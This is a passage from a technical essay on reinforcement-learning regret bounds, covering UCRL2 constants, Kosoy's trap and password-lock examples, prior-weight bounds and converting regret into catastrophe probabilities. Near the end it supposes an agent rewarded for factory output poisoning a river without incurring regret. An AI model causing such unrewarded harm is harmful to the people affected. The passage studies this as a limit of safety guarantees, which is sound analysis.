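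Their algorithm, UCRL2, is optimistic. It keeps a set of environments that are statistically plausible given what it has observed, finds the one that promises the highest average reward, and follows the optimal policy for it. It recomputes that policy whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled. With probability at least 1−δ, its regret satisfies

regret ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

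for every T greater than 1. The same agent satisfies the bound at every T, whereas Kosoy's theorem needs a different agent for each horizon.

The lower bound applies to any algorithm, for any S and A of at least 10, D of at least 20·log_A(S) and T of at least DSA. There is then some environment of that size in which the algorithm's expected regret is at least

0.015 · √(D · S · A · T).

An example with 20 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 30, a million steps and δ = 0.05 meets all the conditions. The lower bound on regret is about 1,160, or 0.12% of the maximum possible reward of one million. The upper bound is about 260 million, or 260 times that maximum, and it becomes informative only after about 1.2×10¹¹ steps. By a corollary in the same paper, 2.9×10¹³ steps are enough to bring the average loss per step down to 0.1.

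The two bounds differ by a factor of about 228,000. The ratio of the constants, 34 to 0.015, contributes a factor of about 2,270. The different dependence on the diameter and the number of states contributes a factor of √(DS), about 24, and the logarithm contributes a factor of about 4. Most of the gap therefore comes from the constants, which are usually omitted when such results are quoted.

Later work reduced the bound's dependence on D and S. For a variant of UCRL2 with tighter statistical estimates, an earlier analysis had given a bound proportional to D√(ΓSAT) up to logarithms, where Γ ≤ S is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) reduced this to √(DΓSAT). With D = 30, that makes the bound about five times smaller, but the improvement comes from the proof, not from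 better behaviour by the agent. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) claims √(DSAT) up to logarithms for a related algorithm, which would match the lower bound's dependence on all four quantities.

Bounds that match in rate can still differ in their constants and in the terms that grow more slowly than √T. The rate omits these lower-order terms, but they can make up most of the bound when T is small, which is the early phase that the objection concerns. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) improves them for another successor of UCRL2 and argues that they should not be overlooked in practice.

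The lower bound is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) calls it "universal", and it does apply to every algorithm, but it shows only that each one does badly in some environment, which need not be the one it faces. The proven loss is also small, never more than 1.5% of the available reward, because T must be at least DSA. After a million steps in the example, these two theorems show only that the worst-case regret of UCRL2 is between 0.12% and 100%.

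### Rates that hide the finite case

Some published results are less informative at a fixed γ than their own proofs. Kosoy has also derived a bound for environments without traps in which regret falls roughly as (1−γ)^(1/2). A tenfold reduction in regret then takes a horizon about a hundred times as long, rather than ten thousand times as long with an exponent of 1/4. The bound also replaces the number of states and actions with measures of how complex the set of hypotheses is. But she states it only as a limit: the ratio of the regret to this rate eventually stays below a constant, and she doesn't give the γ from which this holds. She remarks that a concrete bound for a fixed γ can be extracted from the proof, but that its form is "somewhat convoluted". The objection about limits therefore applies in full to the theorem as stated, though the concrete bound could answer it.

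Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, kept the finite statement. They wanted agents that can learn in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe completely. A hypothesis in their framework assigns to each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and nature may choose from that set as it likes, even maliciously and in response to what the agent has done. The agent's regret is its shortfall from the highest reward that some action guarantees against the worst choice nature could make. Their main theorem holds for every number of rounds T and every δ:

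regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here β bounds the total error of the agent's predictions, α bounds how much they overestimate its rewards, and δ is the chance that either bound fails. The decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), measures how much reward an agent may be forced to lose per round while it can't easily distinguish hypotheses within a distance of about ε. It is small if every mistake that loses a lot of reward also helps the agent tell the hypotheses apart.

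For finite classes, Appel and Kosoy give explicit values of α and β, so one can calculate the last two terms without guessing a constant. With ten hypotheses, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, those terms come to only 0.7% of the maximum reward. The first term depends on the problem. Appel and Kosoy bound it for a class called robust linear bandits, again with explicit constants. If all the size and shape parameters in that bound are set to 1, the first term is 116% of the maximum reward at a million rounds, so the total is vacuous. At a hundred million rounds, with δ = 0.0001, the total is 18%.

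Their definition of learnability is also stricter than the one from 2017. A class is learnable if some algorithm, which may depend on T, keeps its worst-case regret over the class from growing faster than T^p for some p < 1. This excludes the gambler from the previous section, whose chance of ruin was 1/log₁₀(H), since T/log T eventually outgrows T^p for every p < 1. It also excludes learning each environment in a long list at its own pace, because the bound must hold for the worst environment in the class. The definition still allows an algorithm to take T^0.9 bad steps at the start, or to perform as badly as possible for every T up to a trillion.

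Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that their lower bounds are not tight. For example, if the decision-estimation coefficient shrinks as ε^(1/2), the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2), leaving aside the difficulty of prediction. These bounds are enough to determine whether a class is learnable by their definition, but not how quickly it can be learned.

Appel and Kosoy also apply the theorem to decision processes that run in episodes, with L steps per episode, S states and A actions. Their regret bound after T episodes is of the order of √(L²S³AT), up to logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so the new one is better for large enough T. The earlier work scaled rewards differently, which accounts for one factor of L. After correcting for that, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A. With 20 states and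 10 actions, the earlier bound is therefore the stronger guarantee for about the first 13 billion episodes. The new algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T.

### Competence in a world too large to learn

All the bounds for decision processes discussed so far get worse as the number of hypotheses, the number of states or the diameter grows. For an agent acting in the physical world, these numbers are effectively infinite. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, claim to avoid this dependence. They describe an agent that approaches its long-run performance in a time independent of the environment's complexity, and that can operate "with some level of competence in any environment".

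The agent compresses everything it has observed into one of S internal states and learns the value of each action in each state. It starts with optimistic estimates and lowers them as evidence comes in. Its discount factor increases over time, so that its effective horizon after t steps is proportional to t^(1/5). Ignoring constants, it plans about 16 steps ahead after a million steps. A single agent therefore moves through the discount factors, and its designer doesn't have to fix the running time in advance.

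Dong and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy that uses only the same S internal states, so the rate depends on that policy's averaging time τ and not directly on the complexity of the environment. The averaging time is the smallest number τ for which the policy's average reward over any T steps, starting from any history, is within τ/T of its long-run average. The environment's details matter only through τ and what they call distortion, the largest difference in the best attainable value between two histories that the agent cannot tell apart because they lead to the same internal state.

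They illustrate this with a service station where the agent observes only whether a customer is present. Each customer pays a dollar, and fast service costs 50 cents per step. Slow service is free but discourages future customers, since arrivals depend on the longest of the last dozen service times. The agent does not track those times, but in simulations it still learned that its choices affect arrivals and increased its earnings, while two simpler agents kept to slow service.

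If the distortion is zero, the regret after T steps is at most of the order of

(√(SA) + τ) · T^(4/5) + SA · T^(1/5) + τ⁵.

With 20 internal states, 10 actions and τ = 30, and with constants and logarithms set to 1, the average loss per step falls below 1 after about 2.7×10⁸ steps and below 0.1 after about 1.7×10¹³, whatever the size of the environment. The corresponding figures for Kosoy's ten hypotheses are 4.6×10⁸ and 4.6×10¹². The second threshold takes longer to reach here because the average loss shrinks as T^(−1/5), which is slower than Kosoy's H^(−1/4). Dong and colleagues point out that T^(1/2) regret cannot be achieved in their setting without terms that grow exponentially with S and A.

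If the distortion is not zero, part of the loss never goes away. The long-run loss per step is provably at most four times the distortion, and in some environments no policy restricted to the agent's internal states can bring it below the distortion itself. Distortion is measured in total discounted reward, without the factor of 1−γ, so the upper bound is vacuous if two situations that the agent can't tell apart differ in expected total by just a quarter of one step's maximum reward.

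The claim about "any environment" is also weakest where there are traps. In Kosoy's trap example, every policy earns 0 once the agent has played the fatal action b. A policy can have a finite averaging time only if its long-run average is the same from every history, so here that average must be 0. The policy that always plays a has an infinite averaging time, so the bound does not apply to it. The agent has a guarantee only relative to policies that earn nothing in the long run, and an agent that plays b on its first step meets that standard.

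## How the prior and the class of environments set the constant

Kosoy's 2019 bound becomes informative so late partly because it has to hold under every hypothesis, however implausible. A defender of regret guarantees can therefore reply, correctly in principle, that an agent whose prior gives high probability to environments like the real one should do well there long before it could do well everywhere. A short inequality shows how much such a prior helps at a given discount factor.

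### Dividing by the prior weight

Suppose the agent gives hypothesis k a prior weight w_k, where the weights add up to 1, and follows whichever policy has the highest expected value under this prior. Theorists call such an agent Bayes-optimal. Let R_k be its regret if hypothesis k is true, and let R̄ be its average regret, w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … No term of this sum is negative, because no policy can beat the best one. Any single term is therefore at most the whole sum, so w_k·R_k ≤ R̄, and

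R_k ≤ R̄ / w_k.

Hutter proves this inequality in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, with one further step that makes it easier to use. No policy has a lower average regret under the same prior than the Bayes-optimal one, so we can replace R̄ with the known average regret of any other algorithm, even though the agent does not run that algorithm. The argument does not involve a limit, so the inequality holds at every γ.

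The drawback is that the bound for each hypothesis is the average regret divided by that hypothesis's weight, so a smaller weight gives a looser bound. Hutter suggests weights of the form 2^(−b), where b is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment, so that simpler environments get more weight. If the average regret is H^(−1/2), with a constant of 1, the bound for a hypothesis with weight 2^(−b) is 2^b/√H, which falls below 1 only when H exceeds 4^b.

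| Cost of the true hypothesis | H at which the bound reaches 1 | H at which the bound reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1,024 | 100,000 |
| 10 bits | 1.0×10⁶ | 1.0×10⁸ |
| 20 bits | 1.1×10¹² | 1.1×10¹⁴ |
| 100 bits | 1.6×10⁶⁰ | 1.6×10⁶² |

At one step per second, 1.1×10¹² steps take about 35,000 years. Twenty bits is also very little, less than three characters of ordinary text, while 100 bits is about twelve. The choice of programming language matters here too, because it affects program length, and ten extra bits multiply the required horizon by a million. Theorists usually ignore this choice because switching languages changes all lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. If average regret fell as H^(−1/4), the rate in Kosoy's 2019 theorem, each extra bit would multiply the required horizon by 16 instead of 4.

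A Bayes-optimal agent can incur all its regret under one unlikely hypothesis, so the bound obtained by dividing average regret by the prior weight can be exact. For example, an agent that earns 0.99 per step might have a button beside it. Under the first hypothesis, with weight 0.999, pressing the button raises the reward to 1 forever. Under the second, with weight 0.001, pressing it lowers the reward to 0 forever. The agent cannot tell the hypotheses apart without pressing. Pressing has an expected value of 0.999 per step, so the agent presses at once. Its regret averaged over the prior is only 0.00099 per step, but its regret under the second hypothesis is 0.99, which is the average divided by 0.001.

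Hutter also shows that a Bayes-optimal agent weighs performance in different environments unevenly. If another policy does worse than the Bayes-optimal one in a single environment, its gain in any other is at most that loss multiplied by the ratio of the two prior weights. For a 5-bit and a 20-bit environment, the ratio is 32,768. A policy that lost 0.00003 in the 5-bit environment could therefore gain as much as 0.98 in the 20-bit one, and the agent would still be Bayes-optimal if it didn't adopt that policy.

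### Why prediction pays less for the same bits

In some learning problems an unlikely hypothesis costs far less. The standard example is prediction with expert advice. In each of n rounds, the learner follows one of many experts, and afterwards it sees how well every expert did. A common method gives each expert a starting weight w_k and multiplies it by e^(−η·loss) after every round, where the loss lies between 0 and 1 and η sets how strongly the learner reacts. The learner then picks an expert with probability proportional to the current weights. Its expected total loss exceeds that of expert k by at most

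ln(1/w_k)/η + ηn/8.

The prior weight enters through its logarithm because the weights of worse experts shrink exponentially as their losses accumulate, so even an expert that starts with a tiny weight overtakes them fairly soon. With the best choice of η, which depends on w_k, the sum is √(n·ln(1/w_k)/2). For a 100-bit expert (w_k = 2⁻¹⁰⁰), that is about 5,900 over a million rounds, or 0.6% per round. The inequality for Bayes-optimal agents became informative about a 100-bit hypothesis only at a horizon of 10⁶⁰.

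In the expert setting, the learner gets the same information whichever expert it follows, and following a bad expert for one round does not affect later rounds. An acting agent may lack these advantages.

*The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) studies a setting where only the first advantage is missing. In a bandit problem, the agent chooses one of K actions in each of n rounds and sees a noisy reward for that action alone. Lattimore asked whether an agent can have especially low regret when one favoured action turns out to be the best, as a company might want for its existing strategy. With experts, the agent can do this with little extra regret when another action is best. But with bandit feedback, if the worst-case regret for the favoured action is B, some other action must have a worst-case regret of at least the order of nK/B.

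To notice that a rival action is better by 0.1, an agent has to try it about 100 times. If the favoured action is actually better by 0.1, those trials add 10 to the agent's regret. An agent that must keep its regret to about 10 when its favourite is best therefore cannot reliably detect advantages smaller than 0.1. Over a million rounds, missing an advantage of that size can lead to regret of up to 100,000. Lattimore describes this loss as "enormously higher" than with experts, and calls the results "elegant, but disappointing".

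Even when all K actions are treated equally, regret under bandit feedback does not grow logarithmically with K. Over n rounds, the best worst-case regret grows as √(nK) with bandit feedback and as √(n·ln K) in the experts setting, where the learner sees every action's reward. With about a million actions, each taking 20 bits to specify, and a million rounds, average regret per round in the experts setting is at most 0.26% of the reward range. The bandit bound is about 100%, ignoring constants.

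Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar result for agents facing one of N arbitrary environments. With high probability, their algorithm is near-optimal on all but about N·log²N steps, and they prove a matching lower bound. The number of bad steps grows roughly in proportion to N, which is exponential in the number of bits needed to single out one environment. This count excludes the lasting loss from traps, because they judge each step from the agent's current position.

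To keep some of the advantage of prediction, Kosoy suggests dividing the state of the world into a background, which the agent cannot influence, and a foreground, which it can. Ordinary sequence prediction has only a background and works even with infinitely many states. A bound for the mixed case might therefore depend on how hard it is to recover from mistakes in the foreground alone. Such a bound would matter most for an agent that affects only a small part of a large world. Kosoy offers this as a research direction, not a theorem.

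### Recent bounds in bits

Some recent results state their bounds in terms of prior weight or description length. In *The Universality Lens*, Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025) study a learner that predicts a sequence of n symbols by averaging the predictions of many models, weighted by a prior. The learner loses log₂(1/p) bits on each symbol, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. If the true model has prior weight w, the learner gives the whole sequence at least w times the probability that the true model does, so its total loss exceeds the true model's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a model with a 100-bit description and prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the excess over a million symbols is at most 0.0001 bits per symbol.

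They then improve on this by counting all the models close to the true one. If models within a distance ε² per symbol have a combined weight W, the excess loss per symbol is at most

ε² + (1/n)·log₂(1/W).

Feder and colleagues use this to explain why very large neural networks can learn from relatively little data. In such a network, many parameter settings produce the same or nearly the same predictions. A simple pattern can therefore have a large combined weight even if each setting that produces it has almost none. In this sense, a pattern's simplicity depends on the network's architecture as well as on the pattern itself.

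The same idea partly carries over to agents that act. Take a group of environments with combined prior weight W, and suppose that each policy's value differs by at most δ between any two of them. Applying the division to the whole group bounds the agent's regret in each member by R̄/W + 2δ. The relevant number of bits is then the number needed to describe the environment accurately enough to act well, which may be far smaller than the number needed to describe it exactly. But the condition must hold for every policy, so two environments that differ only in whether one button is fatal do not belong in the same group, even though they look the same to an agent that never presses it.

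*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that limited computing power can make regret depend heavily on description length, even in prediction. In each of T rounds, the learner receives an item, predicts its yes-or-no label, and then sees the correct label. A fixed rule from a known class determines the labels, and d (the VC dimension) measures how rich that class is. The items come from an unknown process that may have complicated dependencies over time, but some program of K bits can simulate it within a known time limit.

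An algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with T can keep the expected number of mistakes to about d·log T + d·K. For an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with T and the time limit, when d is fixed, they prove the much weaker bound

d·log T + d·2^(K + 2·log K),

again up to a constant factor. With d = 1, K = 20 and constants of 1, the slow algorithm makes at most about 40 mistakes in a million rounds. The bound for the fast one is about 420 million mistakes, so it is vacuous until T exceeds that. These are upper bounds, so they do not show that every fast algorithm must do so badly. Voitovych and colleagues also assume that the labelling rule does not change in response to the learner's predictions, whereas an agent's actions normally do affect what happens next.

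### Learning a countable class without a common rate

Kosoy's two 2017 results about countable classes (those whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) hold only in the limit, and their proofs show why neither gives a rate for the whole class.

Proposition 2 extends learnability from the finite subsets to the whole class by switching between policy families. The kth family learns the first k environments, so beyond some horizon H_k its regret is at most 1/(k+1) in all k of them. We can choose these horizons to increase without bound. The combined family uses the kth family when the agent's horizon lies between H_k and H_(k+1).

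If H is between H₉ and H₁₀, for example, the agent's regret is at most 10% in the first nine environments, but the proof implies nothing about its regret in the tenth. The proof also doesn't limit how far apart the horizons H_k are, so H₉ could be a thousand steps and H₁₀ a trillion.

By Proposition 1, the Bayes-optimal agent learns any learnable countable class, as long as its prior gives every member a positive weight. The proof starts by choosing a small number ε and a finite set of environments that together have all but ε of the prior weight. At long enough horizons, the given family has regret of at most ε throughout this finite set. Outside the set its regret could be as high as 1, but those environments have a combined weight below ε. The family's average regret is therefore at most 2ε. The Bayes-optimal agent's average can be no higher, and dividing by the prior weight gives

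R_k ≤ 2ε / w_k.

(Kosoy has 3ε, because her version allows the agent to be only approximately Bayes-optimal.) Letting ε shrink to zero completes the proof.

For example, suppose the kth environment has prior weight 2^(−k) and the twentieth is the true one. To bring its bound down to 0.1, ε must be about 5×10⁻⁸. The finite set then has to contain the first 25 environments, and the family must have regret below 5×10⁻⁸ in every one of them. So the proof's guarantee for the twentieth environment doesn't apply until regret is also that low in five environments the agent considers even less likely. If regret falls slowly in any of those five, the guarantee is delayed, whether or not the agent is slower in the twentieth.

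The bound improves if one rate covers the whole class. Hutter notes that if some policy's regret stays below the same function of the horizon in every environment, its average regret across environments does too. The Bayes-optimal agent's regret in environment k is then at most that common rate divided by w_k. An infinite class may have no such rate. Lattimore and colleagues identify compactness as a key criterion for whether a uniform bound on the number of bad steps is possible. Roughly, a class is compact if, for any desired accuracy, finitely many of its members approximate all the rest that closely.

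### A lock with thirty binary digits

Kosoy's example of a password-guessing game shows that the environments themselves can cause the delay, so a better proof would not necessarily supply the missing rate.

An agent has two buttons, 0 and 1, and faces a lock that opens when it enters the right sequence of 30 digits. After a wrong sequence, it starts again. The agent earns nothing until the lock opens, then earns 1 per step for as long as it keeps pressing 0. The lock has no traps, and an agent that knows the key can open it in the first 30 steps. But there are 2³⁰ possible keys, or about 1.07 billion, and trying a wrong key rules out only that key. Trying half of them takes 1.6×10¹⁰ steps, or about 510 years at one step per second.

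If all keys are equally likely, no agent can do better on average than trying them one after another without repeats. The average regret of this strategy is as follows.

| Effective horizon H | Lowest possible average regret |
|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 97% |
| 10¹⁰ | 70% |
| 10¹¹ | 14% |
| 10¹² | 1.6% |

These are lower bounds for every algorithm, so no better proof could bring them down. Kosoy uses the example against a natural hope about regret. In bandit problems, there is a result in which average regret grows only as the square root of the prior's entropy, a measure of how many bits the agent has to learn. One might therefore expect regret in general to grow only modestly with an environment's description length and with the time it takes to get from one state to another. For the lock, both numbers are around 30, yet the learning time is exponential in the length of the key. (Bounds like that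 of Jaksch and colleagues escape this problem because they grow with the number of states, and the lock has about a billion, one for each sequence of digits the agent may have entered so far.)

The class of all such locks, with every possible length and key, is countable. Every finite subset is learnable because the agent can try all its keys, so by Proposition 2 the whole class is learnable. But for any horizon, the class contains a lock that the agent will almost certainly fail to open. At H = 1,000,000, consider a lock with 1,000 digits. Someone who knows the key opens it in 1,000 steps and loses only 0.1% of the value. An agent that has to guess can try only about a thousand of the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible keys within the horizon. Hence no single rate that tends to zero can bound the regret on every lock in the class, and the delays in Kosoy's proof are unavoidable here.

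The lock is also a favourable case for the reply about priors. If some keys are more likely than others, the Bayes-optimal agent tries them in order of probability. At most 1,024 keys can have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ or more, so the agent tries any such key within its first 1,024 attempts, or 30,720 steps. If the correct key is one of these, the agent's regret at H = 1,000,000 is at most about 3%. If all keys are equally likely, the average regret at the same horizon is more than 99.99%.

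Here, dividing by the prior weight gives a far too pessimistic bound. With equal weights and H = 10¹², the average regret is 1.6%, and dividing by 2⁻³⁰ gives a bound of 17 million. But the agent's regret is only about 3.2% even if it tries the right key last. The bound allows for all the regret falling on a single hypothesis, as in the button example, whereas in the lock example the regret is spread quite evenly over the keys. How the regret is spread depends on how the hypotheses differ.

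Kosoy responds to the lock by asking less of the agent where the only thing to learn is a random string. She suggests separating the structured part of an environment's description, such as the rule that a lock needs a key, from the random part, such as the key itself. A bound might then grow modestly with the structured part and exponentially only with the random part. That would be a large improvement for environments whose descriptions are long but mostly structured. She gives the form of such a bound but has not proved it.

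### The cost of the worst mistake

The class of environments also affects the constant through the mistakes it allows. In a post on traps, Kosoy remarks that most known regret bounds contain a number, such as the diameter or a related quantity, that reflects how bad a mistake can be. She finds this unsatisfactory because the worst possible mistake then determines the whole guarantee.

If the environment from the previous section, which has a diameter of 30, gains a cellar that takes a million steps to leave, its diameter rises to about a million. The regret bound of Jaksch and colleagues rises in proportion, by a factor of about 33,000. Because the bound on average loss shrinks with the square root of the running time, the agent needs about a billion times as many steps for the same guarantee. This is true even if the cellar contains nothing worth having and a sensible agent would stay out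 of it.

Kosoy calls such mistakes "quasi-traps". The agent can recover from them, but on short time scales they act like traps. For an agent with a horizon of 10,000, falling into the cellar is about as bad as being destroyed, though the two are completely different in the limit. She argues that an agent should be optimistic only about uncertainty that it can resolve with little loss, and that a method built on this principle could give much stronger bounds. An agent can avoid the cellar without trying it only if its prior, or an advisor, gives it some reason to think the cellar is bad.

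### What a good prior has to contain

The inequality also shows how much prior weight a designer must claim for the true environment. Keeping regret there below a target r requires a prior weight of at least R̄/r on that environment, or on a group of nearly equivalent ones. Suppose that average regret is H^(−1/2) and the target is 5%. At H = 1,000,000, the required weight is 2%, or at most 5.6 bits. At H = 10¹⁰, it is 0.02%, or at most 12.3 bits. Making the horizon 10,000 times as long therefore raises the limit by less than seven bits.

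The reply about priors is correct, but anyone who relies on it must justify the prior. For any environment, some prior gives it a weight of one half, and under that prior the regret there is at most twice the average. Claiming that the constant is small means claiming that the designer has already ruled out most of what could have been true. This is plausible in some applications. An engineer who knows a factory well, for example, may be able to reduce the possibilities to a few dozen. The claim needs a much stronger argument when the agent is meant to act in the world at large.

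Feder and colleagues offer a partial argument of this kind. They think modern network architectures already fit naturally occurring data well, so the patterns in such data tend to have large combined weights. The success of large networks at prediction gives this some support. But a prior that is good for prediction may still be poor for acting safely. It can predict all the usual data very well and still give almost no weight to the truth about an action nobody has tried, as in the example of the button.

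The prior must also give the true environment nonzero weight, or the inequality gives no bound at any horizon. Kosoy considers this a serious problem for realistic agents, which can only use hypotheses simple enough to compute with, while the world contains other agents at least as complicated as themselves. She writes in her overview of the field that a satisfactory theory would have to solve this problem even if one assumed there were no traps and accepted a factor of 2^K in the regret, where K is the environment's description length. That factor again comes from dividing by the prior weight, for a prior that halves the weight with every extra bit of description length.

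Bad hypotheses can also do damage, even if the prior includes the true one. When Kosoy acknowledged in 2017 that the speed of convergence "certainly depends on the prior", she was worried about an adversary who controls part of it. The inequality gives a rough estimate of how small a part could matter. Suppose the adversary's hypotheses have a combined weight q, and the agent would have a regret close to 1 in all of them at its actual horizon. The average regret is then at least about q, so the bound for the true environment is vacuous whenever q is as large as that environment's own weight. If the true environment takes 20 bits to describe, its weight is about a millionth, and the adversary needs only that much of the prior. The agent may still do well in practice, but this isn't guaranteed. In the button example, a false hypothesis with a larger weight leads the agent to take a fatal action.

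The 2017 post also gives a way to avoid writing an elaborate prior by hand. Kosoy considers an advisor who does not know the true environment but has beliefs about it. The agent's prior covers many sets of beliefs the advisor might hold, and the agent assumes that the advisor's beliefs are well calibrated. She proves that, in the limit, the agent does as well on average as anyone could with the advisor's beliefs. The relevant weight is then the one the prior gives to the advisor's actual beliefs, so the agent has to learn what the advisor thinks instead of learning everything about the world by itself.

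This can greatly reduce the number of bits if the advisor's behaviour reveals those beliefs quickly. But the theorem still requires a very reliable advisor, and its guarantee is an average over the environments the advisor considers possible. If the advisor assigns a real danger a probability of one in a thousand, the agent may accept that danger for a small gain, just as the agent with the button does. Kosoy gets a separate guarantee for each environment only when the environments the advisor considers possible form a learnable class. Otherwise the designer has to defend the advisor's probabilities, and people disagree about whether any fixed set of probabilities deserves that much trust.

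## From a regret bound to the chance of a catastrophe

A regret bound limits how much value an agent loses on average, but people who worry about catastrophes want to know the chance that the agent does something terrible. At any fixed γ, a short calculation turns the regret bound into a limit on that chance, whatever learning method the agent uses.

### The loss from each action

The loss from an action is the best normalised value the agent can attain at that point in its history, minus the best it can attain if it takes that action, with both values counting rewards from that step on. The loss is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. In Kosoy's trap example, the fatal action loses 1, while a mistake that forfeits a single reward loses at most 1−γ.

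Write ℓₜ for the loss from the action at step t, counting from 0. The best value attainable at step t is then ℓₜ, plus the weighted reward (1−γ)rₜ, plus γ times the best value attainable at step t+1, averaged over what the environment might do next. Applying the same equation to step t+1, then to step t+2 and so on, gives

V* = E[ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …] + (1−γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E stands for the expected value. The last term is the value the agent achieves, so

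regret = E[ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …].

This is a version of Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma (2002). *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) uses the lemma to split an agent's regret into one piece for each state. Its version covers policies that depend only on the current state, but the lemma extends to agents with memory if one treats the whole history as the state.

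Now suppose that the agent's regret is at most B, and let P be the chance that by step n it takes an action that loses at least Δ. Whenever this happens, the discounted sum of losses is at least γⁿΔ, because no other term is negative and so nothing can offset it. The regret is therefore at least P·γⁿΔ, which gives

P ≤ B / (γⁿ · Δ).

With B = 0.01, Δ = 0.5 and n = H, the factor γⁿ is about 0.37, so the chance is at most about 5.4%. The table gives the upper limit for other cases, all with B = 0.01.

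| By step | Action loses all the value | Action loses half | Action loses a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H/10 | 1.1% | 2.2% | 11% |
| H | 2.7% | 5.4% | 27% |
| 2H | 7.4% | 15% | 74% |
| 3H | 20% | 40% | vacuous |

The formula cannot be improved without more information about the agent. An agent that acts perfectly until step H, and then has a 5.4% chance of taking an action that loses half the value, has a regret of almost exactly 0.01.

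The same reasoning covers gradual losses. If the agent loses 0.001 of the value at each of 500 steps, no single action looks catastrophic, but the losses add up to 0.5. Replacing "an action that loses at least Δ" with "actions that together lose at least Δ" leaves the formula unchanged. The formula also limits the expected number of actions up to step n that each lose at least Δ, which is useful when a harm can happen more than once.

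If B bounds only the regret averaged over the agent's prior, then P is also an average over the prior. The limit for a single hypothesis is the averaged limit divided by that hypothesis's prior weight, as it is for regret.

### A one-in-a-million limit

Suppose a designer wants the chance of losing half the value within one horizon to be at most one in a million. B must then be about 1.8×10⁻⁷. If regret falls as H^(−1/2), with a constant of 1, the horizon must be about 3×10¹³ steps, or 940,000 years at one step per second. If regret falls as H^(−1/4), the rate in Kosoy's 2019 theorem, the horizon must be about 9×10²⁶ steps, or about two billion times the age of the universe at the same speed.

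Requiring safety only in the first million steps hardly helps. The discount over those steps is negligible at such horizons, so B can rise only to 5×10⁻⁷, and the first figure drops from 3×10¹³ to 4×10¹². Each further tenfold cut in the acceptable chance of a catastrophe multiplies the required horizon by 100 at the faster rate and by 10,000 at the slower one.

The bound becomes strong enough at these horizons, but the agent may be safe long before then. Still, a designer who relies on expected regret alone can claim that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million only after showing that the agent is almost perfect in every other respect. A 1% loss from ordinary mistakes is thousands of times the total regret that such a claim allows.

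### Harms that the formula misses

Suppose an accident loses the agent 100 steps' worth of reward but has no lasting effect. At H = 10,000 the loss is 0.01, so with B = 0.01 the formula gives 270%. A probability can't exceed 100% anyway, so this doesn't limit the chance of an accident, but it does limit the expected number of accidents to 2.7 per horizon. If regret falls as H^(−1/2), that limit grows as H^(1/2), reaching 270 accidents per horizon at H = 10⁸.

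If a harm does not affect the reward, Δ is zero and the formula gives no limit. For example, an agent rewarded for a factory's output can poison a river without incurring regret, as long as output does not fall.

All losses must also fit on one scale with a maximum of 1. If bankruptcy and human extinction would each stop all future rewards, they lose the same value, so the formula doesn't distinguish them. The designer can separate them by assigning extinction a loss of 1 and bankruptcy a loss of only 0.001. Limiting the chance of bankruptcy to 5% within a horizon then requires a B of 1.8×10⁻⁵ instead of 0.018, which at the faster rate takes a horizon a million times as long. Scoring the gravest harm as far worse than the others therefore weakens the guarantee against those others.

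Finally, regret measures only the risk an agent takes beyond what an optimal policy would take. In the earlier button example, suppose the 0.999 and 0.001 are real chances in the environment, not just the agent's uncertainty about it. The optimal policy then presses the button, so an agent that presses it has zero regret and a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin.

### The price of ruin

In the comments on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt, the DeepMind research scientist who argued that Kosoy's agent must have linear regret, also questioned the bounded scale. He first asked why the agent would not let the advisor choose every time. Kosoy answered that this loses a large fraction of the value, up to about half in the example with three actions.

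Everitt then asked whether the agent's prior has to contain information about which states are risky. He argued that if there is always some probability that an action has infinitely negative value, the agent is always better off asking, however small the probability and however large the penalty for asking. The argument is valid, since any positive probability of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite, but an agent that reasoned this way would never act without asking.

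Kosoy rejected the premise. Value in her framework is bounded, so the agent can weigh the risk of a trap against the loss from asking the advisor. The policy in her proof delegates only if every action has an expected loss, by its current beliefs, of at least 1/(β·H^(1/3)), where β again measures how strongly the advisor prefers better actions. If H = 1,000,000 and β = H^(5/6) = 100,000, this threshold is 10⁻⁷, so the agent may act alone when it believes it has nearly a one-in-ten-million chance of losing everything at that step. Over the whole horizon, such risks can add almost 0.1 to its regret.

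Bounded value therefore lets the agent become independent, but only because the designer treats ruin as a finite loss. The conversion formula has no equivalent of Everitt's infinite loss, and someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad will find no regret bound reassuring. Among people who accept a finite loss, the remaining dispute is about its size.

### Averages and tails

The conversion formula assumes the worst about how regret is spread across runs. An expected regret of 1% can mean that the agent loses 1% in every run, or that it loses everything in one run out of a hundred. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) proved that one much-studied group of good learning algorithms is not close to the first case.

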